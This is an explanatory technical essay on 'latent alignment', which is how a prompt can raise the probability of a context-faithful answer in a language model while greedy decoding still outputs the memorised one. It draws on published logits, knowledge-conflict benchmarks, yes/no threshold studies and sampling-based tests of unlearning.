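# Latent alignment: why a prompt can raise the probability of the faithful answer without changing what the model says

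## How a model turns scores into an answer, and how a prompt can conflict with memory

In latent alignment, a prompt makes the wanted answer more probable, but the language model still gives a different one. Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *PromptCD*, along with a change to the decoding rule that aims to close this gap between probabilities and output. In one case, they asked LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, for the official language of the country of Marcellin Champagnat, a French priest. The prompt contained the false sentence "The official language of France is English" and an instruction to answer from the supplied text. "English" became far more probable than without the prompt, but the model still answered "French".

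In research on this problem, a faithful answer is one that agrees with the supplied text, even where the text is false, so the faithful answer here was "English". This matters in practice because many applications put retrieved documents in the prompt to give a model newer or more specialised information than its training provided. The documents don't help if the model answers from memory anyway, but a model that always follows them will repeat their errors.

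### From scores to a word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026). At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position.

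Logits can be negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the model's operator chooses. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose that a vocabulary had only three tokens, and that a prompt raised the logit of "English" from 1.0 to 2.4 without affecting the other two. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities would be these:

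| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 3.0 | 0.844 | 3.0 | 0.626 |
| English | 1.0 | 0.114 | 2.4 | 0.343 |
| Italian | 0.0 | 0.042 | 0.0 | 0.031 |

The probability of "English" triples, but "French" is still the most probable token. The same can happen with a much larger increase, such as from 0.001 to 0.49, if another token has a probability of 0.50.

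Greedy decoding chooses the most probable next token. In the example it outputs "French" on every run, both before and after the prompt, so a person who saw only the output would conclude that the prompt had no effect. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so "English" would appear in about 11 runs out of 100 before the prompt and 34 out of 100 after it. Over a longer text, the two rules soon produce different outputs. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a top token with a probability of 0.45 at every step. Sampling would pick the top token ten times in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts, while greedy decoding would do so every time.

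Temperature changes how strongly sampling favours the leading token. With the prompt, a temperature of 0.5 gives "French" a probability of 0.767 and "English" 0.231, while a temperature of 2 gives them 0.509 and 0.377. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, so it doesn't affect greedy decoding. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

The margin is the logit of the memorised answer's token minus the logit of the supplied text's token. Above zero, the memorised answer leads. In the example the margin falls from 2.0 to 0.6, and in the France case it stood at 0.516 after the prompt. The margin also fixes the ratio between the two probabilities, because both have the same denominator in the softmax formula and it cancels:

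p(memorised) / p(supplied) = exp(margin / T)

At a temperature of 1, a margin of 2.0 makes "French" about 7.4 times as probable as "English", and a margin of 0.6 makes it about 1.8 times as probable.

A single logit is a less reliable guide than the margin, which is the difference between the two answers' logits under the same prompt. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a token can have a higher logit under one prompt than under another without being more probable. The added number cancels out of the margin. However, the margin doesn't show whether a third token outranks both answers, in which case greedy decoding outputs neither at that step. Answers also often run to several tokens, and some pairs, such as "United States" and "United Kingdom", begin with the same one, so Bi and colleagues compare the two answers at the first token that differs.

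### Memory against text

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) gave the problem its standard form in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. A model that answers a question about a passage can draw on parametric knowledge, which it acquired in training and holds in its weights (the network's numerical parameters), and on contextual knowledge, which it takes from the prompt. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, defines the parametric answer as the model's response to the question alone, and a conflict as any case where the prompt includes text that contradicts this response. The model's tendency to give the parametric answer is its parametric prior. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of conflict from contradictions between supplied texts, and from cases where a model answers the same question differently when the wording changes.

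Researchers use false passages to tell whether a model's answer came from the passage or from memory. If a passage correctly reports that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, and the model names Germany as the enemy, the answer could have come from either. Longpre and colleagues replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage and asked the question again. In their example the model answered "Germany", which almost certainly came from memory, whereas an answer of "Taiwan" would have to come from the passage.

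Their software made this swap automatically when the answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, usually choosing a replacement from the same category. They then counted only the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, which excludes those it could not answer even without the swap. In a sample of 80 to 100 examples of each type, human graders judged 84% of the passages with same-category swaps fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. They identified the intended answer in 82% of the swapped passages and 91% of the originals. Some apparent reliance on memory may therefore come from passages that no longer read properly.

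Swapping a name in place still has an advantage over writing a new passage. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that regenerated passages can change the sentence structure, the position of the evidence and the path of reasoning, any of which could alter a model's score. Some researchers instead use documents about invented subjects. These force the model to rely on the text, but because it has no memorised answer that conflicts with the text, they cannot show which of the two it would follow.

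The parametric answer is also less stable than the working definition implies. *DisentQA* (2022) describes models trained to give both a parametric answer and a contextual one. The parametric answers changed with the passage that came with the question, though they should have stayed the same. A model's response to the question alone therefore approximates what its memory contributes when a passage is present.

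### Test sets and measures

Three counterfactual test sets recur in this research:

- MQuAKE, by Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), changes one or more facts and then asks a question that depends on them through two to four steps, such as who is married to the British prime minister after a change of prime minister.
- ConFiQA, which Bi, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Context-DPO* (2024), contains 18,000 questions with passages that GPT-4 wrote around true facts and in which the researchers then replaced the relevant names.
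- Counterfactual Natural Questions applies the name swap of Longpre and colleagues to questions from Google searches and passages from Wikipedia.

The France case has the same multi-step form as the questions in MQuAKE. The model must work out that Champagnat was French before it can apply the false sentence. Zhong and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, could recall, but a different model may not have memorised the same facts.

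Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs. Context*, score responses to these test sets with three measures, which *PromptCD* also uses. ConR, the recall of context, is the percentage of responses that match the contextual answer. ParR, the recall of parameters, is the percentage that match the memorised answer. The memorization ratio, which goes back to Longpre and colleagues, combines them:

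MR = ParR / (ParR + ConR)

For LLaMA-2-7B-chat on MQuAKE, *Parameters vs. Context* reports a ConR of 31.2% and a ParR of 21.6%, which gives a memorization ratio of 40.9%. The two recalls add up to only 52.8%, so at least 47% of the responses matched neither answer, and the ratio leaves them out. Mistral-7B-Instruct on counterfactual Natural Questions had a ConR of 46.2% and a ParR of 58.6%. These add up to more than 100%, so some responses must have matched both answers, as a response would if it repeated the passage's claim and then corrected it. ConFiQA's stricter scoring does not count a response as faithful if it rejects the text's answer or also gives the original one.

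*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises another problem with interpreting low ratios. A model may score near zero either because it follows the text or because it never knew the original answer.

All of these measures use only the finished response. In the three-token example, greedy decoding yields a memorization ratio of 100% both before and after the prompt, although the probability of "English" has tripled. To detect latent alignment, researchers have to examine the logits or probabilities as well as the text.

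### Inside the network

The language models in these studies are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. At each token position, a transformer maintains a running vector called the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a sum to which every layer adds two updates, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network. Attention combines information from earlier positions and is the only way a sentence in the prompt can affect the position where the answer begins. The feed-forward network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which produces the logits. Because this multiplication is linear, researchers can divide a logit into the amounts that individual components contributed, as *A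 Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, to estimate which parts of the network favoured "French" and which favoured "English".

### Three accounts of the gap

Bi and colleagues hold that the prompt raises the score of the contextual answer, but too little to overcome the parametric prior, so the memorised answer stays ahead. A second account is that the output scores already reflect the prompt, but greedy decoding hides its effect by choosing only the top token. A third account is that memory overrides the prompt inside the network. This view draws on a related experiment in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), in which a 28-layer model was told not to use a particular word. Successes and failures diverged only in the last six layers, where in failures the feed-forward networks promoted the forbidden word more strongly and attention suppressed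 it less.

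## The first account: the prompt works, but too weakly

The idea that a prompt can raise an answer's score, but not enough for the model to give that answer, is older than the term latent alignment. It comes from research on knowledge editing, which aims to update particular facts in a model without retraining it. In-context editing does this by putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why this usually works and why it sometimes fails in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*.

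### Stubborn knowledge

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example of each outcome in the published version of *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*. When the model was asked which country Tesla's chief executive is a citizen of, it answered "United States". With the sentence "Assume Tesla's CEO is Jack Ma" in the prompt, it answered "China". The model was also asked where the spouse of the creator of WWE Velocity, a wrestling programme, was born. The prompt told it to assume that the creator was Hoshino Gen, a Japanese musician whose wife was born in Japan. The model replied that the creator was Vince McMahon, "not Hoshino Gen", and again answered "United States". Bi, Liu and colleagues call facts that resist editing in this way stubborn knowledge.

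In 2024, Bi and colleagues compared the model's next-token distribution for the question alone with its distribution for the question plus the new fact. They recorded the logit and rank of each answer's first token, with rank 1 being the highest logit. The added fact raised the logits of the new answers considerably, while the logits of the memorised answers stayed about the same or fell somewhat. The new answer usually ranked first, and in the remaining cases it ranked high but not first. Bi and colleagues suggested that these failures may come from too much confidence in the memorised answer or too little in the new one.

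The 2024 paper uses the term "stubborn knowledge" inconsistently. In the abstract, it means facts in which a model gained excessive confidence during pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, so the definition includes a cause. In the body, it means cases where editing fails for either of the two reasons. The researchers chose facts for their test sets by the model's behaviour alone. They asked several questions about each new fact and selected the facts for which in-context editing had failed more than 33% or more than 67% of the time.

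LLaMA-2-7B-chat followed the new fact on 85.4% of ordinary MQuAKE questions, with a prompt that included worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. On the two stubborn sets, its accuracy was 56.4% and 37.8%. The model again did worse on facts it had failed to update before, but this doesn't show that confidence from training was the reason. A model could also fail repeatedly because it can't complete the reasoning that connects the new fact to the question. An accuracy of 37.8% is also too high for a set of facts with a failure rate above 67%, so the scored attempts can't have been exactly the ones the researchers used for selection. Some of the stubbornness may have come from particular questions rather than the facts.

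### Polarity prompts and latent alignment

In 2026 Bi and colleagues extended the analysis from added facts to instructions. They define polarity prompts as a pair of instructions for one target behaviour, such as answering from the supplied text. The positive prompt encourages the behaviour, and the negative prompt suppresses it or asks for a competing one. Their examples for faithfulness are "Please answer the question faithfully based on the provided context" and "Please answer the question based on your own parametric knowledge". They add each instruction to the same question and compare the model's next-token probabilities to measure how far the instructions shift them.

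They distinguish latent alignment from behavioural emergence, in which the wanted answer appears in the text. They describe the raised logits as a "willingness" to be faithful, but they measured a change in the scores of particular tokens, so the word is a metaphor for that change and not a separate finding about the model. They kept the name "stubborn knowledge" for the facts on which the response doesn't change, and they also kept the two causes from 2024.

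Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) use "latent alignment" in a different sense in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They paired safe statements with harmful ones on the same subject, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". They added "Yes" or "No" to each statement, ran it through a model and extracted its hidden representation, a vector from a given layer of the network. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to turn these vectors into scores between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's estimate of whether the statement is true. Latent alignment in their sense is consistency between these scores. For example, if the safe statement followed by "Yes" scores high, the harmful statement followed by "Yes" should score low. The model doesn't have to generate an answer, so their results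 on 16 models don't bear directly on whether a prompt can raise an answer's probability without changing the output.

### How the researchers found the deciding token

A response is often a full sentence, and most of its tokens don't reveal whether the answer came from the text or from memory. Bi and colleagues use a procedure called Knowledge Token Capturing to find the position that does. It takes the two answers as strings of text, together with the logits at every position of the response, and works as follows:

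1. Identify any text that the two answers share.
2. Go through the response one position at a time, skipping every position where the top token belongs to neither answer.
3. At the first position that remains, go down the vocabulary from the highest logit to the lowest. If the first match is a token that both answers share, move on to the next position.
4. Otherwise, record the highest logit among tokens from the contextual answer and the highest among tokens from the memorised answer. The place of each token in the sorted vocabulary is its rank.

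*Parameters vs. Context* contains a nearly identical version of the algorithm and illustrates it with a question about which country London is in and a passage that places London in France. If the response begins "London is located in", the algorithm skips those words and compares "France" with "England" at the next position. Shared tokens need their own rule because some pairs of answers, such as "United States" and "United Kingdom", start with the same word. An earlier paper from the same group, *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024), compares that pair at "States" and "Kingdom". In *Context-DPO*, Bi and colleagues had also used a simpler version that tracked only the contextual answer.

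The procedure can reveal a change that the finished response conceals, but it records a distribution only where the top token belongs to either the answer from memory or the answer from the text. It therefore excludes responses that give a third answer, which could be about half of all responses, judging by LLaMA-2-7B-chat's recall scores on MQuAKE.

The model also generates a separate response for each prompt, so the recorded positions can follow different words, and a difference in logits may partly reflect those words. In the WWE Velocity example, the model had already departed from the new fact when it wrote "Vince McMahon", well before it reached the country. The procedure would compare "United" with "Japan", the first tokens of the two final answers, and find a low score for "Japan". That score would mostly result from the earlier choice of name and wouldn't show how close the model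 had come to writing "Hoshino".

The matching rule is also loose as written. It accepts a token that forms any part of an answer, so a short word can match by accident, as "is" does in "English". The pseudocode doesn't specify how the software screens out such matches.

### What each prompt did to the scores

Bi and colleagues report that, across MQuAKE, positive prompts substantially raised the scores of contextual answers and brought many more of them to rank 1, while memorised answers stayed largely stable or declined slightly. Negative prompts raised the scores of memorised answers and had a negligible effect on contextual ones.

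They describe these changes as shifts in probability, but only the memorised answer's logit can have stayed stable. Probabilities add up to 1, so a memorised token that starts above 0.5 must lose probability when another token overtakes it. Logits are not directly comparable between prompts, so the evidence is stronger for a narrower margin between the two answers than for the claim that nearly all of the movement came from the contextual answer.

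An earlier experiment supports the broader idea that the relative strength of the two answers decides the outcome. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* examines methods that aim to make models more accurate by changing either how they choose tokens or their internal activations. These methods raised the probability of memorised answers and lowered that of contextual ones. When LLaMA-2-7B-chat was tested with MeLLo, a procedure that splits multi-step questions into single steps, it followed the new facts on 54.5% of questions without the methods, but only 22.6% to 39.4% with them. Models also followed the new facts more often when the gap in probability between the new and memorised answers was larger, as the first account predicts. However, some of the methods also changed internal activations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the final scores.

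### Six cases

*PromptCD* lists six questions that Bi and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-7B-chat, three successes and three failures. In the table, each arrow goes from the value without the positive prompt to the value with it, and ranks are in parentheses. The margins are differences between the published logits.

| Question | False fact supplied | Memorised token | Contextual token | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
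| Continent of Lou Pearlman's country | The United Kingdom is in Asia | Europe: 27.933 → 21.625 (1 → 2) | Asia: 20.547 → 22.312 (3 → 1) | 7.386 → −0.687 |
| Official language of *Screen International*'s home country | The United Kingdom's official language is Italian | English: 20.219 → 19.875 (1 → 2) | Italian: 10.461 → 20.179 (25 → 1) | 9.758 → −0.304 |
| Citizenship of the creator of *Devious Maids* | Marc Cherry is a citizen of Bulgaria | United: 16.641 → 12.211 (1 → 4) | Bulgaria: 5.586 → 18.500 (186 → 1) | 11.055 → −6.289 |
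| Official language of Roberto Merhi's country | Spain's official language is Arabic | Spanish: 19.438 → 19.435 (1 → 1) | Arabic: 17.435 → 18.141 (11 → 2) | 2.003 → 1.294 |
| Continent where the band Blur originated | London is in Australia | Europe: 27.391 → 22.730 (1 → 1) | Australia: 13.734 → 18.094 (12 → 3) | 13.657 → 4.636 |
| Official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country | France's official language is English | French: 19.266 → 17.578 (1 → 1) | English: 12.211 → 17.062 (4 → 2) | 7.055 → 0.516 |

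In the paper, the Pearlman question is about a capital, but both answers are continents, so the wording is probably a mistake. The four cases other than Pearlman and Merhi had already appeared with the same logits in the 2024 study of added facts, so it is unclear whether the instruction or the supplied fact produced the shifts.

The Bulgaria case shows how large a change a prompt can make. The memorised answer was "United States", so the procedure recorded its first token, "United". Without the prompt, "United" was about 63,000 times as probable as "Bulgaria" at a temperature of 1, and 185 tokens ranked above "Bulgaria". With the prompt, "Bulgaria" ranked first and was more than 500 times as probable as "United". The supplied sentence contained the answer directly, but to use it the model had to connect the series to its creator, Marc Cherry.

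The prompt also had a strong effect in the English case, the report's opening example. It reduced the lead of "French" over "English" from a factor of more than 1,100 to a factor of 1.7. A further rise of just over 0.516 in the logit of "English" would have changed the greedy output. Bi and colleagues treat this as typical of stubborn knowledge, where they think the remaining gap is often extremely small. In 2024 they wrote that "English" lagged by "only 0.516", but the 2026 paper calls the same gap a "distinct margin".

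In the Australia case, the margin fell by 9.0, more than in the English case, but it had started at 13.7. The remaining margin of 4.7 meant that "Europe" was still about 100 times as probable as "Australia", and a third token ranked between them. The model could also have avoided the false fact about London by connecting Blur with England and England with Europe.

The Arabic case failed for nearly the opposite reason. "Arabic" began only 2.0 logits behind "Spanish", the smallest gap of the six, but its logit rose by just 0.7 and that of "Spanish" hardly moved. The rank of "Arabic" improved from 11 to 2, which makes the effect look stronger than it was, because the ten tokens initially above it were all within about two logits of it.

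These examples also fit poorly with the reported stability of memorised answers. In three of the six, the memorised token's logit fell by more than 4, and in the Pearlman and Blur cases it fell by more than the contextual token's logit rose. Bi and colleagues selected the cases as illustrations, so they don't refute a pattern across the whole test set. But they show that the margin can narrow through a fall in the memorised token's logit as well as a rise in the contextual token's.

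### Too much confidence in memory, or too little in the text

The two causes that Bi and colleagues propose are hard to separate from the final margin alone. When the memorised answer leads, its score could equally be too high or the contextual score too low. The starting margin and the size of the shift are more informative. Australia looks like a case of a strong memory, because even a large shift left the margin well above zero. Arabic looks like a case of a weak response to the prompt, because a moderate shift would have been enough to change the answer.

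A strong memorised answer doesn't reliably predict failure in this small group. The three successes began with margins of 7.4, 9.8 and 11.1, while two of the three failures began with smaller margins of 2.0 and 7.1. Two of the successes had the larger shifts. In the third, the Pearlman case, a shift of 8.1 was enough only because the margin had started lower than Australia's. Excessive confidence from pretraining, the cause given in the 2024 definition, is therefore at most part of the explanation.

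Three of the questions ask for the official language of a country, and their prompts supply false statements of the same form, yet the margin fell by 10.1 for the United Kingdom, 6.5 for France and 0.7 for Spain. Bi and colleagues' account treats the size of the push as decisive, but it doesn't explain why that size varies so much between nearly identical sentences.

It is also unclear how often a prompt makes the contextual answer more likely but the model still gives the memorised one. The text of *PromptCD* refers to "frequent instances" but gives no rate, and in 2024 Bi and colleagues wrote only that there were "still instances". Other results for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on MQuAKE set rough upper limits for two prompts. With the worked examples and step-by-step reasoning of the 2024 study, the model failed, for whatever reason, to give the new answer on 14.6% of questions. With the plain prompt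 in *Parameters vs. Context*, the memorised answer appeared in 21.6% of responses. The true rates may be much lower, since some of these failures would have involved no rise in the contextual answer's probability.

The group's own measurements on stubborn facts differ on how probable the contextual answers usually are. In the 2024 study, ordinary in-context editing mostly gave new answers low probabilities. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, which used 2,000 examples from a stubborn set, the unmodified LLaMA-2 chat models often gave contextual tokens a probability between 0.8 and 1.0, and most of these tokens ranked in the top five. Greedy decoding always selects a token with a probability above 0.5, so many of the facts in that set weren't stubborn under that prompt. Differences in the prompts or in the recorded positions could explain the conflict, but either would mean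 that stubbornness depends on the test conditions as well as on what the model memorised.

Bi and colleagues conclude from the failed cases that prompting is "a probabilistic bias rather than a deterministic control mechanism". A positive prompt makes faithful answers more likely, but it can't guarantee that any particular one will rank first. They therefore strengthen the prompt's effect during decoding by contrasting the scores under the positive and negative prompts. This assumes that the prompt moves the score in the right direction, but not far enough. The English case fits this assumption well, but the Arabic case fits it less well because the prompt moved the score so little that there was not much to strengthen.

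## The second account: the signal is in the output scores and the choice of the top token hides it

The second account starts from the same logits as the first, but places the prompt's effect in the output distribution, where greedy decoding conceals it, rather than inside the model. Bi and colleagues come close to this view when they attribute unfaithful answers to "standard decoding strategies such as greedy search", but they conclude that the contextual answer needs a stronger push. If the second account is right, reading the same scores differently may be enough.

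Choosing the most probable output makes sense for some purposes. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* connects this rule with 0–1 loss, a scoring scheme that gives full credit for exactly the right output and none for any other. Greedy decoding makes the same kind of choice one token at a time. Suppose one continuation is correct in 45% of similar contexts and every alternative is correct less often. Always choosing that continuation gives the most correct choices, but a reader would see it 100% of the time. Sampling would produce it 45% of the time, preserving the information about how likely it was.

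### From margins to sampling frequencies

The second account makes a prediction that researchers can calculate in advance. The contextual answer's share of the probability that the two answers hold together depends only on the margin and the temperature:

share = 1 / (1 + exp(margin / T))

The table applies this to the three failed cases that Bi and colleagues published. The last column treats the two tokens as the only possible ones.

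| Contextual token | Margin | Share at T = 0.5 | Share at T = 1 | Share at T = 2 | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it once, at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.516 | 26.3% | 37.4% | 43.6% | 7 |
| Arabic | 1.294 | 7.0% | 21.5% | 34.4% | 13 |
| Australia | 4.636 | 0.009% | 0.96% | 9.0% | 311 |

For the France question, sampling would quickly reveal the prompt's effect, because the prompt raised the share of "English" from about one part in 1,160 of the shared probability to more than a third. The effect is smaller for the Spain question, where "Arabic" started with a share of 11.9% and the prompt didn't quite double it. In the Blur case, the share of "Australia" rose more than 8,000-fold, from about one in 850,000 to one in 104, but the token would still hardly ever appear. A large relative increase in probability is therefore a poor guide to how often an answer will appear.

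These figures are calculations from published logits, not observed answers. They are upper limits, since other tokens also have some of the probability. They also cover only one position in the response, and under sampling the words before it can vary.

Researchers can still miss the signal if they compare the probabilities of the two answers but record only which is higher. *Memory vs. Context?* classified the answers of 31 models both by matching strings in up to ten greedily decoded tokens and by checking which complete answer had the higher log-probability. The results of the two methods were highly correlated, but both methods would count a memorised answer with a margin of 0.5 the same as one with a margin of 13.

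### A yes/no test with a misplaced threshold

The clearest evidence for the second account comes from a task with no conflict between memory and text. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, lists of premises and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually a negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to all 503 additional false conclusions, and changing the order of the two options made no difference.

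The researchers then subtracted the logit of NO from the logit of YES in each trial. This margin separated valid from invalid conclusions well, with an AUC of 0.887. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid case scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the margin was above zero in every trial, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Greedy decoding uses zero as the threshold, so the model answered YES every time, whether or not the conclusion was valid.

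Villuri and colleagues corrected this with a single threshold, counting the answer as YES only when the margin exceeded about 2.93. They fitted the threshold on 29 of the test's 30 logical structures, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid.

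Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. So the examples mostly shifted the scores relative to the threshold and did little to improve the model's ability to tell valid from invalid. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margin achieved. This suggests that the extra text added computation.

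The same pattern held across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, covering five models. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. How well the margins ranked the conclusions varied much less than accuracy did.

The models also failed in ways that no threshold could correct. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margins of the 4B model (four billion parameters) ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards in one arrangement, with an AUC of 0.03. An 8B model left out both answer words in 113 of 1,200 free-form responses. A threshold fitted to one wording transferred only partly to others. Accuracy was 77% to 83% where the average margins were similar and 63% to 75% where they differed by two standard deviations.

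The margin also left out some of what the model had computed. On the logic task, a linear probe on the 0.6B model's hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the margin. In another task, the model judged whether an ant would end at a given position after two or three moves on a grid. There the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587. The claim that "nothing is hidden inside" was therefore nearly right for the logic task and clearly less so for the grid.

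### A wrong top token and lost information

A model can choose the wrong token even though its scores contain everything needed to identify the right one. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show this with a small counterexample. Let Z be the correct answer, either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose that the model computes these two logits:

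S = (0, Z − 2)

If Z is 0, the logits are 0 and −2. If Z is 1, they are 0 and −1. The first logit is higher in both cases, so greedy decoding always chooses answer 0 and is wrong half the time. But anyone who knew how the logits depended on Z could correct every error by checking whether the second logit was −2 or −1. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would also reveal a difference, because it would choose answer 1 in about 12% of draws when Z was 0 and 27% when Z was 1.

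The argument also has a general form. Let R be the model's final hidden state, S the candidate logits, Ẑ the top candidate, and H the uncertainty that remains about Z once one of these is known. Since the model computes S from R, and Ẑ from S, no step can add information about Z:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

The gap between the first two quantities is the information lost in computing the logits, and the gap between the last two is the information lost by keeping only the top candidate. In the counterexample, the first gap is zero and the second is one bit, which is the whole answer. If a probe can read the correct answer from a hidden state when the output is wrong, then at least one of the gaps is above zero, but the probe result doesn't identify which.

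To tell the two accounts apart, researchers have to compare a decoder that reads the hidden state with one that reads the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Their prompts paired six names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked for one name's task. The last checkpoint made 193 errors on the test prompts, and on these the hidden-state decoder had no detectable advantage over the logit decoder. This is weak evidence that no information was lost between the hidden state and the logits, because both decoders did poorly, with accuracies of 14.0% and 18.1% among 25 possible tasks, and each had only 20 training examples per task.

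The correct task ranked second in only 43 of the 193 errors (22%), and the median gap between its logit and the top task's was 1.629, so most of the errors weren't near misses. At a temperature of 1, that gap would give the correct task about 16% of the two tasks' combined probability. In a separate test, six models tracked a variable's value through Python programs, and no probe recovered the correct value better than the logits did. Both tests relied on information in the prompt, with no conflicting memorised answer, so they support the general argument but don't show that it explains the France case.

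### What greedy tests miss

Research on unlearning gives a better idea of how much a greedy test can miss in practice. Unlearning is further training meant to stop a model from reproducing particular information. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Under greedy decoding the model seemed to have forgotten them, but sampling still produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%, though the true probabilities may have been lower. In another test, pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores on a question but clearly different results over 1,024 sampled responses.

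In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how the risk of leakage grows with repeated attempts. Their score, leak@k, is the expected leakage of the most revealing response among k samples. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about invented authors, applied unlearning methods to remove the facts about 20 of them, and sampled 200 responses to each of 400 questions about those 20. A separate model judged whether each response implied the true answer. With NPO, a widely used unlearning method, the score rose from 0.206 for one sample to 0.745 for 128.

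Much of that increase probably reflects lucky guesses rather than hidden knowledge. The score of a control model that had never trained on the 20 authors also rose, from 0.169 to 0.622, presumably because some answers, such as an author's genre, are easy to guess in 128 attempts. The difference between the two models, which is a better estimate of what survived unlearning, was 0.037 for one sample and 0.123 for 128. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) similarly warns that researchers testing for memorised text could mistake chance output for evidence of memorisation. A sampling test for latent alignment would need the same kind of control, measuring how often the model gives the contextual answer without the prompt.

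Sampling also loses some of the answers that greedy decoding gets. With NPO, average leakage was 19.0% under greedy decoding and 20.5% under sampling. These averages are close because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while questions that had leaked did so in only 62.4% of samples.

The six cases published by Bi and colleagues would behave in much the same way. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would sometimes produce the faithful answers "English" and "Arabic", which greedy decoding misses, but it would also sometimes miss faithful answers that greedy decoding gets right. In the *Screen International* case, the faithful "Italian" led the memorised "English" by only 0.304, so "English" would take about 42% of their shared probability. If only the two answers counted in each case, one draw per question would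 give an average of 2.8 faithful answers out of six, compared with three under greedy decoding. Sampling makes the prompt's effect visible, but it doesn't make the model more faithful overall in these examples.

Whether sampling reveals anything also depends on its settings. Many systems use top-p sampling, which samples only from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen value p. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage on the invented authors barely grew with more samples when p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but did grow when p was 1, even at a temperature of 0.2. The France case suggests why. If "French" and "English" held nearly all the probability, "French" would have about 63%, and any p below that would exclude "English".

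For answers of several tokens, greedy decoding may not find the most probable complete answer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) illustrates this with two 50-token continuations. The first begins with a token of probability 0.99, but each of the next 49 has a probability of only 0.01, so the total probability is about 10⁻⁹⁸. The second begins with a token of probability 0.01, followed by 49 of probability 0.99, for a total of about 0.6%. Greedy decoding chooses the first. A margin at the first distinguishing token therefore doesn't always show which complete answer is more probable. In tests of Pythia 2.8B on a collection of Enron emails, *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) reports that greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the examples, while sampling from the top 40 tokens could reproduce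 up to 9.04%.

### Where a single correction stops working

The yes/no correction worked because the same two words competed in every trial. A general preference for YES raised all the margins together, so the researchers could estimate and subtract it. Open questions have different candidate answers each time, and "French", "Spanish" and "Europe" each start with a different advantage.

No single correction fixes every published case without causing a new error. To make "Australia" win in the Blur case, a correction would have to subtract more than 4.636 from the margin. But the margin for the Spain question was only 2.003 without the prompt, so the same correction would make the model answer "Arabic" even without the false sentence. Subtracting 1.5 would fix the French and Spanish cases without causing this error, but it would not fix the Blur case. Such a correction also requires knowing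 both candidate answers in advance.

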